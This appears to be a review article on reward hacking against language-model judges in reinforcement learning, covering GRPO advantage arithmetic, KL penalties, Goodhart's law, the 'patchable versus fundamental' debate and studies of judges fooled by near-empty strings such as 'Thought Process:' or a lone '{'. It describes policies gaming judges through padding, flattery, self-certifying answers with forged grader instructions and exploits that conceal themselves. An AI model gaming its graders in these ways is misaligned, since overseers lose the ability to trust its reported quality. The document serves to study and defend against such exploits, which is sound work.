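# Language-model judge exploits: patchable artifacts or signs of fundamental non-robustness

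## How a language-model judge becomes a reward, and how a policy learns to exploit it

A language-model judge is a language model that scores or compares the outputs of other models. Developers use judges in place of human raters on benchmarks, and also as a source of reward in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model, called the policy, so that its outputs earn higher scores. Judges are cheap and fast, and they agree with people fairly well on ordinary outputs. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that judges often reach over 80% agreement with human judgments.

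Policies trained against a judge have learned to get high scores without doing better work. An exploit is a kind of output that the judge scores higher than its quality warrants. On one view, exploits come from shallow defects in particular judges, which better judges and targeted fixes will remove. On the other, they are the first visible signs that any learned stand-in for human judgment fails when a training process optimizes hard against it. The dispute matters because much of what people want from language models, such as sound advice or good prose, has no automatic check.

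### Kinds of judge

Developers generally prefer to use a rule when one can determine whether an answer is right. For example, a program can compare a final number with the answer key or run code against tests. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) recommends rules wherever possible because they resist manipulation. Developers use a learned judge for answers that no rule can check.

One such judge is the reward model, a language model that outputs a single score for a response. It usually learns from pairs of responses in which a person has marked the better one. In the standard Bradley–Terry setup, the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is a logistic function of the difference between their scores. Training adjusts the model so that these probabilities fit the human choices.

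A prompted judge needs no training of this kind. It is an ordinary chat model that receives an instruction, a question and a response, and returns a verdict. Some prompted judges also receive a reference answer, so they only have to decide whether two answers match, which is easier than working out the answer. Zhao and colleagues write this kind of judge as a function from question, reference answer and response to YES or NO, where YES gives a reward of 1 and NO gives 0.

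Without a reference, the judge has to estimate correctness from the response alone. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used such a judge on grade-school arithmetic. The prompt contained the problem and a proposed solution and asked whether the final answer was correct, yes or no. The reward, between 0 and 1, rose with the probability the judge gave to "Yes" over "No". One problem asked how many pictures three children drew in total. The policy correctly worked out the children's counts as 5, 8 and 28, but added them up to 31 instead of 41. A 7-billion-parameter judge gave the solution 0.82 and accepted it.

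A judge can also use a rubric, a written list of criteria. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), the judge receives the question, the response and one criterion at a time, and outputs yes, part or no. The reward is a weighted sum of those outputs.

Large training pipelines mix these methods. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a reward system for more than 20 tasks. Rules score some tasks, a prompted 72-billion-parameter model scores others using reference answers, and a reward model trained on human preference data scores responses that have no reference answer.

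### One step of training

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common way to update a policy from such scores. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it, Qwen3's developers used it for reasoning, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports using it to train specialist models.

A step begins with a prompt, to which the policy writes a group of answers (64 in *DeepSeekMath*, eight in Wang's experiments). The judge scores each one. To get an answer's advantage, the algorithm subtracts the group's average score from the answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then changes the policy's parameters to make every token more likely in answers with a positive advantage and less likely in answers with a negative one, with a cap on how far one update can go. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the advantage depends entirely on how an answer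 compares with the other answers to the same prompt.

This has a consequence for exploits. Take a judge that gives 1 or 0 and a group of eight answers. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, give the advantage of an accepted answer as √(7(1−q)/(8q)), where q is the share of the group that the judge accepts. The values for a few cases are:

| Accepted out of 8 | Advantage of an accepted answer | Advantage of a rejected answer |
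|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 | +1.62 | −0.54 |
| 4 | +0.94 | −0.94 |
| 7 | +0.35 | −2.47 |

If the judge accepts all eight answers or none of them, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect. Suppose instead that the problem is hard, seven honest attempts fail, and the eighth answer is an exploit the judge accepts. The exploit gets an advantage of 2.47, seven times what it would get if the judge accepted seven of the eight answers, and the update makes the honest attempts less likely. The policy then produces the exploit a little more often, so it appears in more groups and collects more reward.

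Lyu and colleagues found that, early in training, the judges that proved vulnerable accepted 19% to 23% of answers on hard problems and 61% to 67% on easy ones, so an accepted exploit received about 2.6 times as much advantage on hard problems as on easy ones. Policies learned to exploit the judges only on the hard problems. This is the direction the formula predicts, but the hard and easy problems came partly from different collections, so difficulty may not fully explain the difference.

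An exploit can spread only if the policy sometimes produces it and the judge sometimes accepts it, so even a glaring flaw in the judge does little harm if the policy never produces an answer that exploits it. Lyu and colleagues multiply the two rates and call the product exposure. A pattern that appears in 2% of a policy's answers and passes the judge half the time has an exposure of 1%, or about 2.6 rewarded answers in a training step of 256 answers.

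Researchers have documented several kinds of exploit. Near-empty answers contain only a punctuation mark or an opening phrase. Padding and heavy formatting exploit a judge's preference for answers that look thorough. Sycophantic answers agree with whatever the user seems to believe. Self-certifying answers assert their own correctness, and some include a forged instruction to the grader. Persuasive wrong answers, like the miscounted pictures, give fluent reasoning that ends in an error. Fabricated reasoning presents a guess as a derivation. A response can also satisfy every item in a rubric and still lack what the rubric's writer wanted.

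### The KL penalty

Developers can limit this process by penalizing the policy for moving away from a fixed starting model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far it has moved. It is the average, over answers the current policy writes, of the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's probability under the current policy and its probability under the starting model. In its standard form, training maximizes expected reward minus a coefficient β times this divergence. *DeepSeekMath* describes such a penalty as the standard way to limit over-optimization of a reward model, and sets β to 0.04.

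Suppose exploits make up 1 in 1,000 of the starting model's answers, and training produces a policy that writes only exploits. The KL distance between the two is then at least the natural logarithm of 1,000, about 6.9. With β at 0.04, the KL penalty is at least about 0.28, compared with a reward of 1 for an accepted answer. Exploits can therefore still yield a higher net reward than honest attempts when those usually fail.

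Results differ on how much the KL penalty helps. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) trained a policy on arithmetic with a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that was given the true answer. Without any constraint, the policy began writing stray brackets and HTML tags, and its judge scores climbed sharply while its real accuracy peaked early. A KL penalty prevented the worst of this. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that, at a given distance from the starting model, policies trained with the penalty were not measurably better in true quality than those trained without it. On that evidence, the penalty limits how far a policy moves from the starting model but does little to change the direction it moves in.

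Many developers leave the penalty out anyway. *AgentMath* (2025) drops it to make exploration easier, following a GRPO variant called DAPO. Lyu et al. and Wang also trained without it, so their results describe policies that were not penalized for drifting from their starting models.

### Goodhart's law

These failures are examples of Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that high scores from a learned judge go together with real quality early in training. Strong optimization then pushes the policy towards kinds of output that were rare in the judge's training data, where superficial features can dominate the score. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses the same idea by treating the judge's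 score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. A policy can raise its score through quality or through bias, and training rewards both equally.

To see the divergence, researchers need a measure of quality that the policy does not train on. An answer key works for arithmetic, and a stronger judge can serve for open-ended tasks. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used a "gold" reward model this way, and *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) used a 120-billion-parameter model. In the 2026 paper, policies earned almost the highest possible reward from the small judges that trained them, but evaluation by the larger judge revealed severe exploitation when the small judges did not reason before scoring.

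The gap can develop in two ways. In the 2022 experiments, true quality rose for a while and fell only after further optimization. In Wang's experiment, the judge accepted many wrong answers from the start, and real accuracy never clearly improved. Wang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against a 3-billion-parameter judge for 150 steps. On fresh problems, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 69% to 90%, while the share that were correct went from 61% to 59%. Training the same way with the answer key as the reward raised accuracy by about five percentage points, so the judge was the reason this policy didn't improve.

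### Best-of-n selection, and why accuracy is not robustness

Best-of-n selection, also known as rejection sampling or reranking, optimizes for the judge's rating without training. A model writes n answers to a prompt, and the answer the judge rates highest becomes the output. A larger n means more optimization pressure, and the effect is easy to calculate because the model does not change.

Suppose 1 answer in 1,000 is an exploit, and the judge scores every exploit above every honest answer. The judge will then pick an exploit whenever a sample of n answers contains at least one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

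| Answers sampled (n) | Chance that the chosen answer is an exploit |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

Average-case accuracy is how often a judge is right on a fixed sample of ordinary outputs. The judge in this example could score 99.9% by being wrong only about the exploit. A test on 500 ordinary answers would contain no exploit 61% of the time. Robustness under optimization is whether the judge's scores still track quality on outputs produced by optimizing against it. The same judge fails almost completely by that standard at n = 5,000.

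The calculation assumes that samples are independent, that exploits are equally common on every prompt, and that an exploit always wins. Real systems only partly meet these assumptions. If exploits occurred on only one prompt in ten, at a rate of 1 in 100 samples, their overall frequency would be the same, but best-of-1,000 would choose an exploit on nearly all of those prompts and never on the rest, which is about 10% of prompts overall instead of 63%. If a yes-or-no judge accepts half of the honest answers, an exploit only ties with the accepted ones. With ties broken at random, exploits stay at about 0.2% of chosen answers however large n becomes. The risk is greatest when the judge gives exploits distinctly higher scores, or when honest answers rarely pass.

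Reinforcement learning differs again because the policy carries what it has learned from one prompt to the next. Lyu and colleagues' main runs each drew 76,800 answers over 300 steps. An exploit that appeared in 1 in 1,000 answers would occur about 77 times in such a run, even if training never made it more common. That would probably be too few for it to take hold. The exploits that took over first had each already collected between 234 and 804 rewards, and none took hold from a starting rate below about 1.9 rewarded answers per step. The hypothetical exploit would start at 0.26. Lyu and colleagues had to plant their exploits through fine-tuning because their small policy almost never produced them on its own. A rare exploit may therefore fail to take hold in a short run but do so in a longer one, or in one with larger batches.

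*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) warns that the optimization loop can amplify even small, systematic errors. A judge with higher average accuracy can also be easier to exploit. Lyu and colleagues trained the same starting policies against two related judges, one 97.9% accurate on ordinary answers and the other 93.3%. On hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in a single run. The more accurate judge accepted two of the planted patterns on over 60% of problems, while the other accepted them on 13% and 37%.

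## What "patchable" and "fundamental" can mean

"Patchable" and "fundamental" can each mean several things, and only some of those meanings conflict. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave an example on the Dwarkesh Podcast. A policy trained against a language-model judge suddenly earned perfect scores on mathematics problems. Its solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", which the judge rated as certainly correct. Karpathy said that developers can add such strings to the judge's training data with a score of zero, but that the new judge will still have endless other exploits. He thought each round would probably make exploits harder to find, but he wasn't sure. On this account, the exploit is patchable even though the supply of exploits is unlimited, and the problem may still be shrinking.

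### Senses of "patchable"

The weakest claim, which hardly anyone disputes, is that developers can block a given exploit. If a judge accepts a lone "{", a rule can reject that string before the judge sees it. Lyu and colleagues simulate such a patch with a rule that rejects one pattern.

A stronger claim is that developers can block the exploit's whole family. The "{" is one of many answers that contain no work, and a rule against it doesn't block the others. The LessWrong essay *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* is about finding a "semi-general patch" to replace a series of individual restrictions. How hard this is depends on how broadly one defines the family. A program can roughly detect answers that contain no work. But if the family is all answers that sound better than they are, a rule that caught every one would have to be a perfect judge.

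"Patchable" can also mean that the patched judge holds up when a policy is trained against it, which developers test by measuring the true quality of the policy's outputs. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier definitions of reward hacking describe a fixed reward, not an edit to one, so they cannot distinguish removing a bias from shifting it to another feature. They compare policies trained on the original and edited rewards, checking whether true quality rose and whether any other irrelevant feature of the outputs changed.

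Suppose a judge overrates long answers and developers subtract points for length. If answers get shorter and better and no other flaw grows, the patch succeeded. If they get shorter but more flattering, and no more accurate, the patch has shifted the problem to another flaw, which Lamparth and colleagues call bias substitution. If quality falls and no other flaw grows, the patch overcorrected. If quality rises but another flaw grows, they call this a contaminated success.

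The last claim, depletion, is that each successive patch holds for longer, until exploits stop mattering. Suppose an exploit takes hold after 50 training steps, and after each successive patch the next one takes hold after 100, 200 and 400 steps. A developer who trains for 300 steps needs only three patches, even though a fourth exploit would take hold at step 400. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports a broadly similar trend, in which over-optimization tends to shrink as developers repeatedly retrain the reward model.

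### Senses of "fundamental"

The most modest version is that every learned judge has some exploitable error. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formalizes this idea by calling a stand-in reward hackable, relative to a set of policies, if it and the true reward rank some two policies in the set in opposite orders.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. A reward that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because it never ranks a worse choice of rooms above a better one. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

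This is a demanding standard. If the set includes every policy that can choose at random among actions, a stand-in that is not constant is unhackable only if it ranks all policies as the true reward does. But for finite sets of policies, an unhackable stand-in that differs from the true reward always exists under a mild technical condition, according to the corrected version of the result in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026).

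A judge can be hackable in this sense even if training against it improves the policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a definition from earlier work that counts a stand-in as hackable only if optimizing it leaves the policy with lower true reward than it started with. Suppose a policy is right 60% of the time. Training it against a judge raises its accuracy to 70%, with a judge score of 95%. Training it against an answer key would have raised its accuracy to 80%, with a judge score of 88%. The judge is hackable by the first definition because it gives the less accurate policy a higher score, but not by the second because training against it still raised accuracy.

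A further claim is that ordinary training finds such errors. This doesn't follow from their existence, since a policy may never produce them.

The replacement claim is that each patch leaves or creates another exploit that takes similar effort. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes this pattern with an imagined AI that maximizes human happiness. When its programmers penalize giving people heroin, it gives them cocaine instead. When they penalize a list of drugs, it looks for a new drug that isn't on the list. Each penalty removes the current best option, and the next best is often a similar one that the penalty doesn't cover. The argument holds only if, among other things, the options are too many and too varied for anyone to list.

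Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, call reward hacking "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug". In their model, an AI agent divides limited effort among several qualities of its output and puts too little into those the evaluation doesn't cover. But their proof applies whether the evaluation misses nine qualities in ten or one in ten. It implies that some distortion remains after every patch, but not that each new exploit is as easy to find as the last.

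Finally, "fundamental" can mean concealment, where the exploits that remain are those nobody notices. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes how a patch aimed at an exploit's visible wording can leave the mechanism in place, and later outputs then use the same mechanism while looking more compliant. Part of the concealment claim is true almost by definition, because developers patch the exploits they notice, and those that survive are mostly the ones they missed. That would hold even if the only survivors were two harmless quirks, so concealment is worrying only if the surviving exploits still do substantial harm.

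### Where the disagreement is verbal

An exploit can be patchable, in that a rule stops it, even if the problem is fundamental, in that other exploits must exist. The claim that new exploits will replace blocked ones assumes that individual patches succeed, since an exploit that still works needs no replacement. Replacement can also happen after developers block a whole family of exploits, if the next exploit comes from a different family. For example, developers might block every exploit based on length and then find that flattery still sways the judge.

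A system can also improve even if it never runs out of flaws. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) concludes that deployed software always has more security holes left to find. It quotes the security writer Bruce Schneier, who argues that removing many of the easy-to-find ones makes software much safer. Wang and colleagues call the tendency to exploit a flawed reward inevitable, then review ways to reduce it, including judges that developers update as the policy changes.

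A commenter on Arbital's entry noticed this. He wrote that he tends to say "I don't expect X to be a problem" because any design that suffers from X would be unworkable anyway. The entry's author would call the same X serious. The commenter added that "It's not clear if we disagree".

### Where the claims conflict

The "patchable" and "fundamental" views really conflict only over what happens after a judge is patched. For example, they can disagree about whether the patched judge holds up when a policy is trained against it again, or whether the policy learns to exploit the judge's remaining errors. These claims contradict each other only if they refer to the same judge, the same policy and the same amount of training.

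Depletion and replacement conflict more directly, because they predict different trends over successive patches. Computer security has long had a similar dispute. Schneier asked whether software vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. Dan Geer observed in *;login:* that removing one flaw is a clear improvement if there are six, but has no detectable value if there are six thousand. In *Is finding security holes a good idea*, Rescorla examined whether people find new holes in a given program more slowly over time, and his data could not rule out a constant rate. Researchers could make the same measurement for judges by patching an exploit, training again, and recording how much training the next exploit takes.

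The answer also depends on how fast the amount of optimization grows. Suppose each patch doubles the number of steps before the next exploit takes hold, but each new model also trains for twice as many steps. With one patch per model, exploits take hold at the same relative point in every run. Errata Security's *vulns are sparse code is dense* (2016) makes a similar point about software, that flaws in a well-studied program may be sparse while people keep writing new code. Patching could therefore deplete the exploits in one judge at a fixed level of training without depleting them across an industry that keeps increasing the amount of training.

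Depletion and concealment are the easiest to confuse, because people will report fewer exploits in either case. They differ in whether true quality improves as reports decline.

| Claim | After a patch and renewed training | With a better judge | With longer training | Exploits that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patched judge withstands training | True quality rises with the judge's score | Fewer patches are needed | Score and quality stay together up to a stated limit | Too rare or mild to matter |
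| Training finds the remaining errors | The gap between score and quality reopens | The gap opens later, but still opens | The gap widens | Could be obvious or subtle |
| Depletion | The next exploit takes more training to find or does less harm | Less exploitation for the same training | Each extra step adds less harm | Rarer or milder, and no harder to see |
| Replacement | The next exploit takes about as much training and does about as much harm | Little change for the same training | New exploits take over from blocked ones | Could be obvious or subtle |
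| Concealment | Reports fall, but true quality does not recover | Exploits become more convincing | Obvious exploits give way to subtle ones | Harder for people to see |

Here, a "better judge" is one with higher accuracy on ordinary outputs. When a task has an answer key, researchers can check the predictions about harm directly. For advice or essays, a fall in reported exploits may be the only observable evidence, and it is equally consistent with depletion and concealment.

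### Two hard cases

A judge could be correct on every output a policy can reach and still make large, exploitable errors on other outputs. Training that policy would never expose those errors, so there would be nothing to patch, and the judge would be as good as a perfect one for that policy.

"Never errs" must mean more than ranking outputs correctly. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers with true quality 0, 6 and 10, and the judge scores them 0, 4 and 10, which preserves their order. A policy that always gives the middle answer has an average quality of 6 and an average score of 4. A policy that picks the worst or best answer with equal probability averages 5 on both, so the worse policy gets the higher score. Training that continued until the policy always gave the best answer would reach the right result, but training that stopped early might not. If the judge's scores equal true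 quality on every reachable output, each policy's average score equals its average quality, and this problem can't occur.

The other difficulty is the word "reach", because a language model normally gives every string some probability, so strictly speaking nothing is out of reach. If training never made it more likely, an exploit with a starting probability of one in a trillion would have about one chance in 13 million of appearing in a run of 76,800 answers. But training can make it more likely by rewarding similar strings, and the odds also depend on the policy and the length of the run. One can check every option in tic-tac-toe, as Arbital notes, but nobody can check every possible essay. A claim that a judge is safe or bound to fail therefore needs to specify the policy and the amount of training.

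A judge's exploits might all be obvious gibberish, like Karpathy's "dhdhdhdh", and every patch might leave another gibberish string that works just as well. Replacement would then be true of the judge, but concealment would be false, because anyone who read a few outputs would see the problem, stop the run and go back to an earlier version of the policy. The judge still couldn't support long training. Karpathy suggested that a judge might last 10 or 20 steps, but not 100 or 1,000.

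If only gibberish can fool a judge, whether the judge is patchable depends on what counts as part of it. If a simple program can recognize gibberish, developers can run that program before the judge and block every exploit. If only people can recognize gibberish, they have to supervise the judge throughout training. If a learned model filters out the gibberish, the policy can train against that model too, so the filter also has to withstand optimization.

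### Artifacts of one judge and flaws that judges share

An exploit might work on one judge because of an accident in its training, or on many judges because they learned the same thing. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, draw a similar distinction for image classifiers, which mislabel some images after tiny, deliberate changes. In one explanation, the errors are bugs, such as quirks of a finite training sample, and better models might remove them. In the other, a classifier relies on features that help it label ordinary images but that someone can easily alter, so fixing bugs would not remove the errors.

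A judge can go wrong in either way. It might accept "dhdhdhdh" because it never saw anything like it in training. Or it might have learned that answers with detailed working are usually right, which is true of ordinary answers and useful for grading them. A policy can then exploit this by writing detailed working that doesn't lead to a correct answer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) argues that models trained on similar data tend to pick up similar brittle features, so a new judge trained on similar examples would probably learn the same association.

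Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that both explanations can hold at once by constructing altered images that fooled one classifier but rarely fooled a newly trained one. Judges can be tested for transfer too, by trying the exploits that a policy found in one judge on judges trained separately. An exploit that the others reject is an artifact of the first judge, while one that most of them accept reflects a shared flaw.

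The distinction matters for panels of judges. Suppose each of three judges accepts a certain kind of bad answer 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority accepts it only 2.8% of the time. If they all err on the same answers, a majority still accepts it 10% of the time. A policy trained against the panel will drift towards whatever the panel accepts, so errors that were independent on ordinary answers may become correlated. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) notes that combining reward models reduces exploitation without ending it, partly because the models share errors.

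An artifact of one judge is not necessarily easier to fix than a flaw that many judges share. One judge might have an endless supply of gibberish exploits that work on no other judge. Every judge might overrate long answers, but developers who know this can correct for length. Whether an exploit transfers to other judges mainly indicates which remedy to try. A second judge can catch artifacts, while a shared flaw requires different training data or an explicit correction. The hardest flaws to fix are those that judges share with people. If a fluent wrong proof also convinces human raters, they will label it correct, and a judge retrained on their labels will learn to accept it again.

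## Near-empty answers that judges accept, and the attempt to fix them

The best evidence that developers can patch a judge comes from near-empty answers. Zhao and colleagues came across these when a training run collapsed. They were training a policy, Qwen2.5-7B, on 30,000 questions, using Qwen2.5-72B, a model about ten times larger, as the judge. The judge received the question and the correct answer along with each response. During the run, responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the policy moved sharply away from its starting model.

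Zhao and colleagues then gave the trained policy 5,000 fresh questions. In 94% of cases it wrote "Thought Process:" and stopped. Nearly all the other responses were variants of "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge accepted about 90% of them. The run's KL penalty (β = 0.01) didn't prevent the collapse.

An opening phrase fits almost any question, which helps it become dominant in a policy's answers. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) examined this effect using programs as the checkers. Policies exploited a checker's false positives more when the same false positive worked on more prompts. The effect disappeared when each prompt had its own copy of the model, so it occurs because the policy applies what it learns on one prompt to the others.

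### Ten strings and twelve judges

Zhao and colleagues submitted ten strings as complete responses to see how common the flaw was. Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The rest were "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and the word "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. None of them answers anything, so each one a judge accepts is a false positive.

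The questions came from five benchmarks with about 18,000 questions in total. Multi-subject RLVR and NaturalReasoning cover general knowledge and reasoning. The other three are mathematical: GSM8K has grade-school problems, MATH has high-school problems, and AIME has olympiad-level problems. Twelve judges took the test, including two that Zhao and colleagues had built as a fix. Five of the others were well-known chat models:

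| Judge | Multi-subject | NaturalReasoning | GSM8K | AIME | Worst string on any benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 66.2% | 76.6% | 83.4% | 89.1% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 62.3% | 87.6% | 54.0% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 20.2% | 21.5% | 3.6% | 53.6% |
| o1 | 0.9% | 4.8% | 17.6% | 0.4% | 37.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 2.6% | 4.7% | 28.2% | 57.7% |

The benchmark columns show the average false-positive rate over the ten strings. On the multi-subject questions, o1 and Claude 4 almost never accepted the strings. But Claude 4 accepted a blank space on 58% of the MATH problems, and o1 accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." on 37% of the GSM8K problems. A judge that rejects these strings on one kind of question may therefore accept them on another. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

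The ten strings are also only a sample of those that work. Zhao and colleagues searched a collection of 1.5 million short sentences and words for ones similar in meaning to three of their strings. One they found was "Let's do this step by step." GPT-4o accepted it as a correct answer to half of the GSM8K problems.

### Why larger judges often did worse

In the Qwen2.5 family, false positives, such as accepting a lone colon as an answer, rose and fell as model size increased rather than declining steadily. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, accepted the fewest empty answers, but its verdicts on ordinary answers hardly agreed with people's. False positives rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

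Zhao and colleagues suggest that the largest models solve the question themselves, find that their own answer matches the reference, and output YES without really checking the response. They occasionally observed Claude 4 doing this.

They tested the idea by removing the question from the prompt, leaving only the response and the reference answer. The average false-positive rate of Qwen2.5-72B fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K, from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH and from 54.0% to zero on AIME. On NaturalReasoning it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so something else must also be causing false positives there.

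The results in the table only partly fit the explanation. A judge that solves the question itself should accept more empty answers on easy problems, where its own answer usually matches the reference. Qwen2.5-72B, GPT-4o and o1 all accepted far more on GSM8K than on AIME. Claude 4 did the opposite, and LLaMA3-70B accepted most empty answers on both.

Removing the question is an easy patch for mathematics, where a judge can usually compare two final answers without seeing it. Zhao and colleagues warn against relying on this patch elsewhere, because whether two open-ended answers are equivalent often depends on the question.

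### Training a judge to reject empty answers

Their main fix was to retrain the judge. They started with 160,000 examples from an earlier project, each with a question, a reference answer, a response and a verdict. They picked 20,000 of the questions at random, had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each, and kept only the first sentence of each solution. One of these sentences was "To solve the question, we start by understanding the relationship between multiples and factors."

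They labelled all 20,000 fragments NO and added them to the original data, for a total of 180,000 examples. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters to predict the verdicts in the combined set. The fragments are fluent and on topic, so to reject them a judge has to learn to detect a missing answer rather than just gibberish.

Across all ten strings and five benchmarks, the average false-positive rate was 0.1% for the fixed 7-billion-parameter judge and 0.8% for the 32-billion-parameter one. Nearly all the remaining errors were on NaturalReasoning, where the smaller judge accepted a colon 2.9% of the time and the larger one accepted "Respuesta" (Zhao and colleagues' Spanish translation of "Solution") 5.4% of the time.

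A false-positive rate of 5% is probably too low to cause the original collapse. A policy that wrote only "Respuesta" would earn an average reward of about 0.05, compared with about 0.9 for the empty answers in the collapsed run. Honest attempts would normally earn more than 0.05, but "Respuesta" could still earn more than they do on questions so hard that they almost never succeed.

A judge could also reject empty answers by becoming stricter about everything, which would make it less useful, but this fix reduced accuracy on ordinary answers little, if at all. Zhao and colleagues compared the fixed 7-billion-parameter judge with an existing judge that had the same base model but was trained on the 160,000 examples alone. On 500 ordinary responses, they measured how well each judge agreed with human verdicts supplied by five of the paper's authors. They used Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement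 beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. The fixed judge had a kappa of 0.90 and the existing judge 0.91. On VerifyBench, a public test of judges, the fixed judge was right 94.5% of the time and the existing judge 95.0%. On a harder version, the fixed judge was right 84.4% of the time and the existing judge 82.5%.

The existing judge, trained without the extra examples, already had an average false-positive rate of 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the base model used as a prompted judge (with a somewhat different prompt). Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from ordinary training in judging answers. Adding the 20,000 fragments removed most of the remaining false positives and cut the rate on NaturalReasoning from 5.2% to 0.7%.

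Qwen2.5-72B, which had rewarded "Thought Process:" in the collapsed run, also produced the verdicts in the 160,000 original examples. The judge trained on them mostly did not learn to accept empty answers, presumably because Qwen2.5-72B judges ordinary responses well and the examples contained few empty responses. This suggests that accepting empty answers is an artifact of how some models respond to a judging prompt, not a mistake in people's own idea of a correct answer. Developers can easily label an empty answer correctly, which is harder with a fluent wrong proof.

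### Strings outside the training data

The fix worked against at least some related exploits that were not in its training data. Zhao and colleagues checked that none of the ten test strings appeared among the training fragments. The fragments were whole sentences, yet the judge also got better at rejecting punctuation. On NaturalReasoning, the judge trained without fragments accepted a blank space 11.5% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the fixed judge.

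It is less clear how far this protection extends. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) found many more short strings that six open judges accept, and tried a large pool of such strings on the fixed judge. It accepted at least one string from the pool on 2% to 10% of questions, depending on the benchmark. For the judge trained without the fragments, the range was 2% to 11%. Training on the fragments therefore seems to have added very little protection against these strings beyond what ordinary training already gave.

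The 2% to 10% range overstates the danger in one way, because it counts a question as lost if any string in the pool works, and a typical string works much less often. Li and colleagues also appended the strings to real but incorrect solutions, which is closer to what a policy might write, and the fixed judge accepted none of those.

### The fixed judge as a reward

Zhao and colleagues conclude that developers can safely use their repaired judges in training, but they don't report a training run that used one. Their evidence comes from strings they chose themselves, and a policy in training may find others that fool the judges.

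The closest evidence comes from a different judge, Qwen3-30B, which Li and colleagues fine-tuned to reject strings from their pool and then used as the reward in GRPO. They did ten runs with this hardened judge and ten with the original on each of two benchmarks. With the original judge, five runs on MATH and three on GSM8K collapsed into answers that the judge wrongly accepted. None of the 20 runs with the hardened judge collapsed.

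If hardening had made no difference, all three GSM8K collapses would still have occurred with the original judge about one time in ten, and all five MATH collapses about one time in 60. Li and colleagues also report a statistical test comparing the runs, which gave p-values below 0.001 on both benchmarks. The policies' real accuracy was 19.0% with the hardened judge and 15.4% with the original. In this setup, the hardened judge held up when a policy trained against it.

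Li and colleagues also saw 7-billion-parameter policies exploit their judge. Policies did the same when the reward came from General-Verifier, a small model that other researchers had fine-tuned to check answers. In the earlier test, General-Verifier had accepted strings from the pool on less than 4% of questions, so a low false-positive rate on known exploits didn't guarantee that the judge would withstand training.

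### A more accurate judge that failed late

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, ran training long enough to see a judge fail after hundreds of apparently normal steps. They first examined rule-based programs that compare a mathematical answer with the answer key. Such programs almost never accept a wrong answer, but the ones they tested rejected 14% of right answers on average. For example, a program might reject 45° because the key lists π/4.

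They therefore had a learned judge recheck every answer that the rules rejected. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model as the judge, the trained policy averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% when it trained on rules alone.

To improve the judge, they then fine-tuned it on about 20,000 examples of its own reasoning that had led to the same verdict as GPT-4o's. On the difficult answers that rules reject, its precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) rose from 68% to 73%, and its recall (the share of right answers it accepts) rose from 49% to 62%.

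Training with the improved judge went normally for about 450 steps. Then the reward surged, and the policy's benchmark accuracy eventually collapsed. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o regrade a sample of answers at regular intervals, and its scores fell steeply while the judge's rose. The policy had learned to answer with a single character such as "{" or with long strings of gibberish. In one case, where the reference answer was 0.3, the judge described "{" as a set containing 0.3 and accepted it. The rules did not prevent this, because every answer they rejected went on to the judge.

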